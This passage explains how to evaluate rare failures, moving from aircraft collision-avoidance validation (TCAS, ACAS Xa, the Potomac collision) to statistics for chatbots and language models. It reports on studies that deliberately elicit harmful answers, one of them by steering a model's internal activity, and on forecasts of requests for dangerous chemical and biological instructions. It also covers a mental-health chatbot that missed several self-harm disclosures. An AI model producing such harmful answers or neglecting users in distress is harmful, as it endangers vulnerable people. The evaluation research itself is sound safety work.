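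Even when a table is accurate, credit may go to the wrong party. Baseball Reference assigns the change in value on most plays to the batter and the pitcher, although fielders deserve some of the credit or blame. If a doctor follows good advice from an AI system and ignores bad advice, the table measures the combined advantage of the doctor and the system.

Finally, people may disagree about how much the final outcomes are worth, and working backwards carries that disagreement into every entry. The ward's table counts every survivor as 1, although shock can leave lasting damage. For patients with only a fever, antibiotics are better if shock is worth less than 50%. With 60% surviving, this holds if survival after shock counts for less than five-sixths of a full recovery. The recommendation for patients with low blood pressure is much less sensitive to this value and would change only if shock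 were worth more than 97.5%. An evaluator can publish such break-even points, but the designers of an automatic system have to choose a value. For example, the designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X had to decide how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision.

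## Aircraft collision avoidance, a system judged per encounter

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs them to climb or descend. It is silent on nearly every flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. Since the 1980s, engineers have therefore tested the system on encounters in which two aircraft come close, and have compared each outcome with what would have happened without the system.

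The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its instructions in a value table.

### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It can issue a traffic alert, which helps pilots look for the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit vertical speed.

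TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and acts if the time to the closest approach and the expected miss distance are both below set limits. The time limit runs from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 at high altitude, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. TCAS then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

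The rules can fail when people don't behave as the rules assume. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. TCAS also produced more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and its rules were hard to fix. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reported that the justification for some rules had been lost, and that a recent correction to one part had caused unexpected problems in others. It proposed that engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave, and have a computer work out the best instruction.

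### ACAS X step by step

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, describes an encounter with five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the aircraft's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the instruction already in force, if any
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation

The last variable replaces all the horizontal positions, speeds and headings. This keeps the table manageable, because every extra variable multiplies the number of entries.

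The designers then set a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction has a penalty of 1. An instruction is then worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the designers raised the penalty for an instruction to 10, it would have to lower the chance by more than 1 percentage point, so pilots would get fewer needless alerts and less protection. The data don't determine the right ratio. As Katz and colleagues describe, the developers spent 15 months repeatedly simulating and adjusting the system, and the balance had to suit regulators, manufacturers and pilots.

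A computer fills in the table in advance by working backwards from the moment of closest approach, as in the hospital example. The calculation averages over many possible futures, in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's response time varies, whereas TCAS uses only one.

In two kinds of state, the best action is to give no instruction even though a collision threatens. If the aircraft are so close that neither a climb nor a descent would help, an instruction adds a penalty and no benefit. If both are flying level at almost the same altitude and there is still time, it is better to wait until it becomes clear which will be higher. An evaluator who finds that ACAS X gave no instruction just before a simulated collision should therefore look for the mistake earlier in the encounter.

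In flight, the sensors never give the exact state, so ACAS X weights the table's entries by how probable each state is. In this invented example, the other aircraft is probably slightly above:

| Action | Cost if the other aircraft is above (70% likely) | Cost if it is below (30% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 2 | 30 | 10.4 |
| Climb | 30 | 2 | 21.6 |
| No instruction | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

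ACAS X would instruct the pilot to descend. If the probabilities were 60% and 40%, descending would have an expected penalty of 13.2, and ACAS X would wait. It also adds some penalties during the flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground and to rule out instructions that conflict with the other aircraft's.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Alerts are too rare for engineers to test a collision avoidance system on real flights alone, so the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, favours generated encounters. An *encounter model* is a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Engineers fit it to radar records so that it captures the links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. They can then generate as many new encounters as they need.

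The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL used over 12 million flight hours of radar data for its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), and 22,876 close encounters from that data went into the safety model. Some of the aircraft in these encounters had been following TCAS instructions. Where the records showed this, the modellers removed the effect from the flight path, because the baseline would otherwise have included the benefit of the system they wanted to test.

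The event they count is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The simulator runs each encounter with and without the system, and the *risk ratio* compares the results:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability of a near collision without it

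Suppose that 100 of 1,000 encounters would be near collisions without the system. With the system, four of those 100 still happen, and one of the other 900 encounters becomes a near collision because a pilot followed an instruction. The risk ratio is 5%, made up of an *unresolved* part of 4% and an *induced* part of 1%. The unresolved part is a probability of failure on demand. The induced part measures harm in encounters where the system should not have intervened, and a test containing only impending collisions would not detect it. The aircraft in EUROCONTROL's safety encounters therefore all pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, but at a wide range of vertical distances.

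Altimeter errors make it hard to separate unresolved risk from induced risk. If the altimeters show a gap of 60 feet and the system widens it to 330, there is a small chance that the readings are wrong by about 330 feet and that the manoeuvre has brought the aircraft together. Strictly speaking, that risk is induced, and only a system that did nothing could avoid it. EUROCONTROL counts it as unresolved unless the manoeuvre made the aircraft cross in altitude. This reduces the reported induced risk but does not change the total.

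### What the European study found

EUROCONTROL compared the safety of ACAS Xa with that of the current version of TCAS on nine million simulated encounters, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. It concentrated on finding cases where ACAS Xa was worse.

The table shows the results when every pilot follows instructions and the sensors are accurate. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

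| Aircraft carrying a system | Near collisions without it | Left by TCAS | Left by ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | about 2,280 | about 4 (under 0.2%) | about 4 (under 0.2%) |
| Only one | about 1,555 | about 184 (12%) | about 138 to 157 (9% to 10%) |
| All encounters | 3,835 | about 188 (4.9%) | about 142 to 161 (3.7% to 4.2%) |

The lower figures for ACAS Xa apply if the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. Overall, there were 16% to 24% fewer near collisions with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

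The 4.9% risk ratio for TCAS averages encounters in which both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system with those in which only one does, and it fits neither kind. About 98% of the near collisions that TCAS left involved an aircraft without a system. A pilot who flies among small private aircraft should expect a risk ratio nearer 12%. That figure seems solid, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found 12.3% for the same version of TCAS with an American encounter model. Estimates vary more for encounters in which both aircraft carry TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of a 62-fold reduction in risk, which is a risk ratio of 1.6%, at least eight times EUROCONTROL's. When so few near collisions remain, a few unusual encounters in the model can determine the result.

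The results also varied with altitude. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a system, ACAS Xa left more near collisions than TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that several of the worst cases occurred when one aircraft was climbing or descending after the other and ACAS Xa issued an instruction to level off beyond the other's altitude. The fault was so rare that EUROCONTROL ran 6.9 million of its nine million encounters in this band, then scaled the results to the band's real share of traffic. With all altitudes combined, the two systems showed no significant difference in encounters of this kind. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa because the loss was about a tenth the size of the overall gain.

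ACAS Xa also cut false alarms. In encounters taken directly from radar records, it issued 638 instructions where TCAS issued 1,624. Pilots might have wanted some of the missing instructions. In 13 of 86 very close encounters, ACAS Xa issued no corrective instruction, compared with two for TCAS, so it missed a European target for such cases. The aircraft in these 13 encounters were closing very slowly, the simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk, and industry working groups accepted the trade-off.

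### From a risk ratio to a rate per flight hour

A risk ratio shows how much a system helps, but a regulator also needs to know how often near collisions will happen:

near collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of a near collision in each without the system × risk ratio

Measured per flight hour, even an aircraft with no collision avoidance system would look almost perfect. In the European study, the first two terms multiply to 3,835 near collisions in about thirty billion flight hours. This is the rate without a system, 1.28 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one every 7.8 million hours. With TCAS, the rate is 0.049 × 1.28 × 10⁻⁷ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one every 160 million hours. With ACAS Xa, it is one every 186 to 211 million hours.

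Comparing two airspaces by risk ratio and by rate can give opposite results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that the same equipment had lower risk ratios in its American model than in the European model of the time, but more near collisions per flight hour. A major reason was that American aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours, and European aircraft had one every 430.

Neither figure is a forecast of the risk ratio in service. EUROCONTROL estimates that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every three years without TCAS, and has one about every ten years with it, which implies a risk ratio of about 30%. At the simulated 4.9%, collisions would be about 60 years apart. Pilots' responses probably account for much of the difference, because the simulation assumes that every pilot responds correctly after five seconds. EUROCONTROL considers that better compliance would improve safety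 more than better software.

### Pilots, turns and altimeters

ACAS Xa has a clearer advantage when one of the two pilots ignores instructions, with up to 47% less risk than TCAS in EUROCONTROL's simulations. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, also varied how quickly and how strongly pilots respond. The study used four sets of 50,000 encounters, in which two aircraft with the same system were on course for a near collision. When both aircraft flew straight, TCAS and ACAS Xa prevented almost all of these near collisions. Both systems did worse when an aircraft changed its vertical speed during the encounter. Differences in pilots' behaviour had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

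A slow response can be worse than none. In one encounter that Stroeve simulated, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one did not respond. When that pilot responded late, he or she manoeuvred just as ACAS Xa was reversing its instructions, and the aircraft nearly collided. A test that classes pilots only as compliant or non-compliant would miss this.

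Stroeve also criticises how validation studies, including EUROCONTROL's, treat altimeter errors. They simulate the encounter with accurate altimeters and add the errors to the final distance. But an error during the encounter can change which instruction a pilot gets. When Stroeve simulated the errors during the encounter, the estimated probability of a near collision in encounters with turns rose by 6% for TCAS and 63% for ACAS Xa. In encounters with changes in vertical speed, it rose by 8% for TCAS and 20% for ACAS Xa. The increase may have been larger for ACAS Xa because its developers had tuned it to the simplified test.

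This doesn't overturn the European result. ACAS Xa's risk in turns was low to begin with, so a 63% increase may still leave it low. Every aircraft in Stroeve's study also carried a collision avoidance system, while in the European study ACAS Xa's gain when pilots complied came almost entirely from encounters with aircraft that had none. But the finding is a good reason for regulators to test a system with models other than those its designers used.

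### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS gave its pilots a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend, and pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone.

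TCAS withholds all such instructions when an aircraft is below 900 feet while descending or 1,100 feet while climbing. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains that when the designers chose these limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger instructions in aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these false alarms, but nobody ever adjusted the limits, and ACAS Xa has the same ones.

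The investigators concluded that TCAS had worked as designed. By this report's standard, it faced a demand and gave only a warning. Below the altitude limit, the risk ratio is 100% by design, apart from any help pilots get from the traffic alert. The European risk ratios do not reflect this because that study's encounters start at 1,000 feet. A situation outside the encounter model does not affect the result, however dangerous it is.

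Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented simulations of the accident with other equipment. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic alert eight seconds earlier. Lowering its limit to 300 feet would have reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. A version for helicopters, still in development, would have reduced it by more than half even if the jet had kept its existing TCAS. These figures apply to one accident. To set a new limit, regulators would also need to know how many false alarms it would cause on ordinary landings, when pilots are busy and close to the ground.

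According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*, investigators mainly blamed a helicopter route that ran close to a runway's approach path without procedures to reduce the risk, and the failure of several organisations to deal with known dangers, rather than TCAS. Collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection, and here the earlier layers left the aircraft needing it in the one altitude band where TCAS limits its alerts.

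### What other AI systems lack

The method works for aircraft mainly because engineers have good reason to trust their encounter model. Radar records ordinary traffic as well as close calls, so the model has realistic frequencies. A few numbers describe an encounter, and physics limits what can happen in the next minute. Engineers can therefore rerun the same encounter without the system and get a credible baseline. They can also check the simulator against real flights, and ACAS Xa's developers flew 279 scripted encounters partly for this purpose. After deployment, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every instruction they issue, so researchers can keep comparing the model with real events.

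Even with this model, EUROCONTROL considers differences in risk ratio of 0.1 percentage points or less too small to rely on, and warns that a single unforeseen type of encounter could change the assessment of a system. It had to replace its previous models because they were more than a decade old and airlines now fly higher, at different speeds and on less predictable routes.

Hospitals have plenty of records to build a similar model for a sepsis alert, but the patients in them received treatment. Removing the effect of treatment is much harder than removing a TCAS manoeuvre from a flight path, because nobody has equations for an untreated infection as reliable as those for level flight. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is Transluce's set of simulated users, but their frequencies are not those of real users, and a real person in distress may not react to a different reply as the simulated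 one does. For advice in a nuclear crisis, there are no past consultations to fit a model to. An evaluator can put two systems through the same invented crises, as Touchent did, but has no sound way to convert the results into a rate of failure per year.

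## Estimating failure rates for rare situations

EUROCONTROL could run nine million simulated encounters because it had a good model to generate them. Someone evaluating a chatbot or a sepsis alert may have only a few dozen examples of the situation that matters, and has to work out how much they can prove from them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles n crisis cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce the record only 5% of the time:

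(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that a system fails in less than 1% of crises, an evaluator needs about 300 crisis cases without a failure (299 by the exact formula). If crises make up 1% of use and the evaluator draws cases at random, they need to draw about 30,000 cases to find that many crises.

Even good systems often fail this test. A system that fails in 0.5% of crises, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. If it fails in 0.1% of crises, the chance is 74%. An evaluator can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs 473 cases to support the same claim.

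Exposing a bad system takes far fewer test cases than showing that a system rarely fails. System A, which fails in 20% of crises, has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 14 crisis cases. But a system that passes all 14 could still have a failure rate of 19%.

### Exact intervals

When a test does produce failures, the evaluator can calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval. The upper end is the failure rate at which the test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would produce that number or more only 2.5% of the time. If System B fails once in 50 crises, its observed rate is 2% and its interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. If System A fails ten times in 50, its interval runs from 10.0% to 33.7%.

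Neither rate is precise, but 50 crises each are enough to rank the two. If A and B were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

An audit of a real chatbot shows how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. A language model flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's risk classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They judged that 264 involved no such risk, and found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources.

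| Denominator | Failures | Rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 3 of 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.003% to 0.044% |
| Flagged conversations | 3 of 800 | 0.38% | 0.08% to 1.1% |
| Flagged, without those the clinicians ruled out | 3 of 536 | 0.56% | 0.12% to 1.6% |

The rate in the last row is closest to the risk for a user who mentions self-harm, and it is 37 times the rate in the first row. It is probably still too low, because nobody reviewed the conversations that the language model had not flagged. The intervals cover only sampling error, so they don't account for failures in those conversations.

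The audit found no missed cases of suicide risk. Even if all 536 conversations had been about suicide, finding no missed cases would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. All three self-harm failures came from the first batch, in September 2025, and none from the second, in December. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the first batch contained 576 of the 800 flagged conversations. If the failure rate had not changed, all three failures would still fall in the first batch 37% of the time.

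Exact intervals also assume that the cases are independent. For ChatGPT Health's 33 errors in 64 emergency responses, the exact interval runs from 39% to 64%, but those responses were 16 variants of each of four cases. If responses to the same case have a correlation of ρ, and there are m responses per case, then

effective sample size = number of responses / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 64 responses are worth about 7.5 independent ones.

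### Sampling each situation separately

The simplest way to avoid collecting 30,000 random cases is to collect crises on purpose. The evaluator tests a chosen number of cases from each situation and calculates each situation's failure rate. Weighting these rates by how often each situation occurs in use also gives the pooled average.

This reduces the precision of the pooled average less than one might expect. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, for System A with different splits of 1,000 test cases.

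| Routine cases | Crises | Standard error of crisis failure rate | Standard error of pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 12.6 points | 0.16 points |
| 887 | 113 | 3.8 points | 0.11 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 0.14 points |

The middle row is the best split for estimating the pooled average. It follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which makes each situation's share of the test proportional to its frequency multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss in it. A's routine results hardly vary, so crises should make up 11% of the test although they are only 1% of use. If the evaluator instead wants to estimate A's expected harm, with a crisis failure counting 100 times as much as a routine one, crises should make up 93%.

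The evaluator needs a rough estimate of the standard deviations before the test starts, usually from a small pilot. The frequencies have to come from another source, such as usage logs, because the evaluator chose the mix of situations in the test. If the crises in the test are invented, the measured failure rate may differ from the rate in real crises.

### Tail-influence sampling

Many systems work in several steps. A language model might answer a question and then review its answer several times, for example. If an evaluator can restart the system from any state it might reach, they can choose which states to sample most. Bourigault and colleagues adapt Neyman's rule to this problem for evaluators who want the CVaR, the mean result in the worst fraction of runs. Their method, tail-influence sampling, works as follows:

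1. Run a small pilot from every state.
2. Use the pilot to model complete runs and find the cutoff for the worst 10%.
3. For each state, calculate how much each pilot result would move the CVaR estimate, and measure the spread of these effects.
4. Divide the remaining samples in proportion to the spread, with a small minimum for every state.

Suppose each run passes through one of ten equally likely states. In one state, the score is 0 in 10% of runs and 0.56 in the rest. In the other nine, it is 0.33 or 0.67 with equal probability. All ten states have the same mean and variance, so an evaluator who considered only the mean and variance would sample the states equally. But the cutoff for the worst 10% of runs is 0.33, and only the state that sometimes scores 0 can fall below it. Putting nearly all the samples in that state reduces the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate to about a tenth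 of what equal sampling gives.

On a standard simulated task of walking along a cliff edge, tail-influence sampling had a mean squared error 41% lower than sampling states according to how often runs visit them, and 76% lower than sampling complete runs using the same amount of computation.

The pilot is the method's weak point. A pilot of 20 samples has a 36% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 5%, and the state that produces it may then get too few of the remaining samples. On multiple-choice questions with six model calls each, the basic method did worse than equal sampling for two of six language models, with errors 1.4 and 1.8 times as large. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the basic method's allocation with one based on visits, which lowered the error to 6–9% of the error from equal sampling.

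The pilot can also help show whether failures are so rare that CVaR is only a rescaled mean, in which case targeting the tail brings no benefit. Bourigault and colleagues compared the allocation that targets the tail with one that targets the mean, and used the first only when the two differed enough. This rule picked the better design, or one equally good, in 141 of 148 tests.

### Borrowing strength from other situations

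Sometimes there are no more cases to collect. An evaluator might have ten kinds of crisis with only 20 cases of each. *Partial pooling* uses the other nine kinds to improve the estimate for the tenth. In a common version,

pooled estimate = (failures in this situation + k × overall failure rate) / (cases in this situation + k)

An evaluator can estimate the failure rate for a rare situation by adding k imaginary cases, which fail at the overall rate, to the observed cases. The more the true failure rates differ between situations, the smaller k should be. Evaluators usually estimate k from the data.

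Suppose one kind of crisis has six failures in 20 cases, the other nine kinds have three failures in total, and the overall failure rate is 4.5%.

| Failures in 20 cases | Own cases only | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 30% | 17.3% | 8.8% |

For the kinds of situation with no observed failures, the pooled estimates are more believable than 0%. If the kinds are similar, pooling also reduces the average error across all ten.

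In the last row, with k = 100, the kind of situation that failed in 30% of its cases gets an estimate of 8.8% and would pass a limit of 10%. Partial pooling treats unusual results as partly luck, so its estimates are most misleading when one situation really is much worse than the rest, which is the case a safety evaluation is supposed to find.

Choosing k = 100 assumes that the true failure rates of different kinds of situations have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, while k = 20 assumes about 4.5 points. Ten situations provide little evidence about which is right. Evaluators can check the choice by calculating the exact 95% interval from a situation's own cases. For six failures in 20, the interval is 12% to 54%. The k = 100 estimate of 8.8% is outside it, so the evaluator should not trust that much pooling. Evaluators should also not pool situations that they already had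 reason to think were different. For example, data from rainy nights may help estimate the failure rate on snowy nights but would help very little with dry afternoons.

### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a particular message once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who collects 500 answers will find no dangerous ones 95% of the time. *Importance sampling* gets round this by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then reweighting the results much as an evaluator reweights logged cases to match a new mix:

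failure probability = average over sampled answers of [ p_original(answer) / p_unsafe(answer) ] × H

H is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are the ones the original model and the less safe model assign to the same answer.

If the less safe model gives the dangerous answer 20% of the time, each such answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples will be dangerous, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 9%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

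In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put this into practice. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then added it back in while the model wrote its answers, which made harmful answers more likely. Because the importance weights become erratic if the altered model differs too much from the original, they either blended the two models' word probabilities or let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original finish it. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used them for all.

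The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per query but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But at that probability, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one harmful answer, so they are a poor check. Even a direct estimate of 0.1% has an exact confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. They compared a single answer, in which the model always chose its most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

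| Share of requests with at least one harmful answer | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

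The 74% is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, so someone who asks once faces a much lower risk. The figure is also very sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly called one safe answer in 10,000 harmful would flag 63% of requests even if the tested model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, and an evaluator who uses this measure should have people check the answers it is based on.

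A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the failure rate across the situation. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate the failure rate for users in distress, an evaluator therefore has to sample many ways of expressing distress and many answers to each.

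### When the unsafe model fails differently

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that importance sampling, though right on average, can underestimate the failure rate in almost every individual test if the less safe substitute model rarely produces some of the original's failures. Suppose the original model has another kind of dangerous answer, also with a probability of one in 10,000, but the substitute gives it only once in 100,000 times. Each occurrence then has a weight of 10. In 99.5% of tests, 500 samples will contain no such answers, and the estimate will be about half the true total of 0.02%. In the remaining 0.5%, a single occurrence will raise the estimate to about 2%, a hundred times too high.

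Some newer methods don't use a substitute model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original. They stop periodically and use the model's internal activity to move more of the budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. If a failure requires three stages, each with a probability of one in 100 given the one before, its probability is one in a million. Measuring each stage with 10,000 samples gives a typical error of about 17%, while direct sampling would need more than 30 million samples for the same accuracy.

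These savings depend on recognising early signs of failure. If a dangerous answer looks normal until its last sentence, there are no intermediate stages to measure. Angell and colleagues' method has a different limit because it needs the model's weights, which the developer of a commercial model has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't. They also tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering, although they describe how to extend it to conversations.

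### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who has tested only a thousand queries may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be above zero even for a query that has never produced a failure, and the highest probabilities in the test set follow a pattern that can be extrapolated to larger numbers of queries.

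Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, so each step multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is 1.7%.

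The researchers tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most extreme ones. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples per query.

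Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to fill that gap, and accurately forecast the worst probabilities among unseen queries. But those queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, split at random between the test and the forecast, so nearly every unseen query was a rewording of a request they had already tested. Forecasting for such queries is easier than forecasting for a new kind of request.

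Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same population, but a test of 1,000 everyday queries may contain no crises. Its ten worst queries then show how the model fails on unusual everyday requests. There is no reason to expect failures in crises to follow the same pattern, so forecasting them requires a test made up of crisis queries.

### Guarantees for prediction sets

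A system can also report its uncertainty case by case. For example, it might predict that a patient will stay in intensive care for two to six days, instead of giving a single figure of four. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose such ranges so that they contain the true answer with a stated probability, however poor the underlying model is.

To get 90% coverage, the evaluator takes, say, 99 past patients whom the model was not trained on and calculates how far off its prediction was for each. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin on either side of the prediction for the next patient. If past and new patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The resulting range therefore contains the true answer at least 90% of the time.

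This is *marginal coverage*, an average over all patients. Like any pooled average, it can be high even when coverage in a small group is low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) writes it as a weighted mean of the coverage in each group. If crises are 1% of cases, a system can meet a 90% guarantee while covering 91% of routine cases and no crises.

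Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can make the guarantee hold for every possible patient without assumptions about the data, if patients are described by continuous measurements such as exact blood pressure. No past patient will match a new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients exactly like this one always stay for 400 days. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for this patient whatever the truth is must therefore include 400 days in its range at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other length of stay, so the range must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time, even when the real data contain nothing unusual.

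An evaluator can achieve coverage within groups by fixing the groups without looking at the calibration data, then calculating a separate margin from each group's past cases. A group needs at least nine past cases for a finite range with 90% coverage, and at least 99 for one with 99% coverage. With fewer cases, the range must include every possible outcome to guarantee that coverage.

### Coverage for selected cases

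People often choose which predictions to act on after seeing them, and the guaranteed error rate may not hold for the predictions they choose. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the prediction sets should have been wrong 1% of the time. When a set contained only the answer "active", which made the compound look promising, it was wrong more than 30% of the time.

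Jin and Ren's solution is to calculate the margin only from past cases that would have been selected too. They swap each selected case with a past case, apply the selection rule again, and keep the past case if the rule chooses it in that position. The cases they keep form a *reference set*, and the margin comes from the errors in that set.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in intensive care, and staff plan around the five with the longest predicted stays. The reference set is then every past patient whose predicted stay was longer than the sixth-longest on today's list. If 60 of 1,000 past patients qualify, the 90% margin is the 55th smallest error among those 60. That margin might be eight days, compared with three days if it were based on all 1,000 patients.

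The resulting *selection-conditional coverage* guarantee applies to cases that the rule selects. It requires that the past cases and the new one be exchangeable, given the other new cases, and that the selection not depend on the order of the past cases. In practice, the evaluator has to be able to rerun the rule after swapping a past case with the new one. This is easy if the rule is "the five highest scores", but impossible if it is a doctor's unrecorded hunch. If staff decide when to use a system out of habit, they would first have to go through past cases and record when they would have consulted it.

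Jin and Ren tested the method using intensive-care records from 3,000 past patients and 2,000 new ones. In one test, they selected patients whose initial predicted range for length of stay was no more than five days wide, as a hospital might if it trusted only confident predictions. For these patients, the ordinary ranges missed the true length of stay more often than the target rate. The corrected ranges were wider and met the target.

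The guarantee is still an average over the selected patients and over the possible sets of past cases. With only 60 patients in the reference set, a particular hospital's coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 4 percentage points.

### Searching many situations

When evaluators test many situations, some will look bad or good by chance. Whether to correct for this depends on how they will use the results.

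Suppose a developer tests whether a system's failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 situations, with 95% confidence in each, and releases the system only if it passes all 20 tests. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more in any situation has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that situation, and so at most a 5% chance of release.

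Each test must be stricter if the developer switches the system on in whichever situations it passes. If the true failure rate is just over the limit in all 20 situations, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least one test by luck. To keep the chance of any wrong approval below 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 20 and require 99.75% confidence in each situation. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, so each situation needs about 600 cases without a failure instead of 300.

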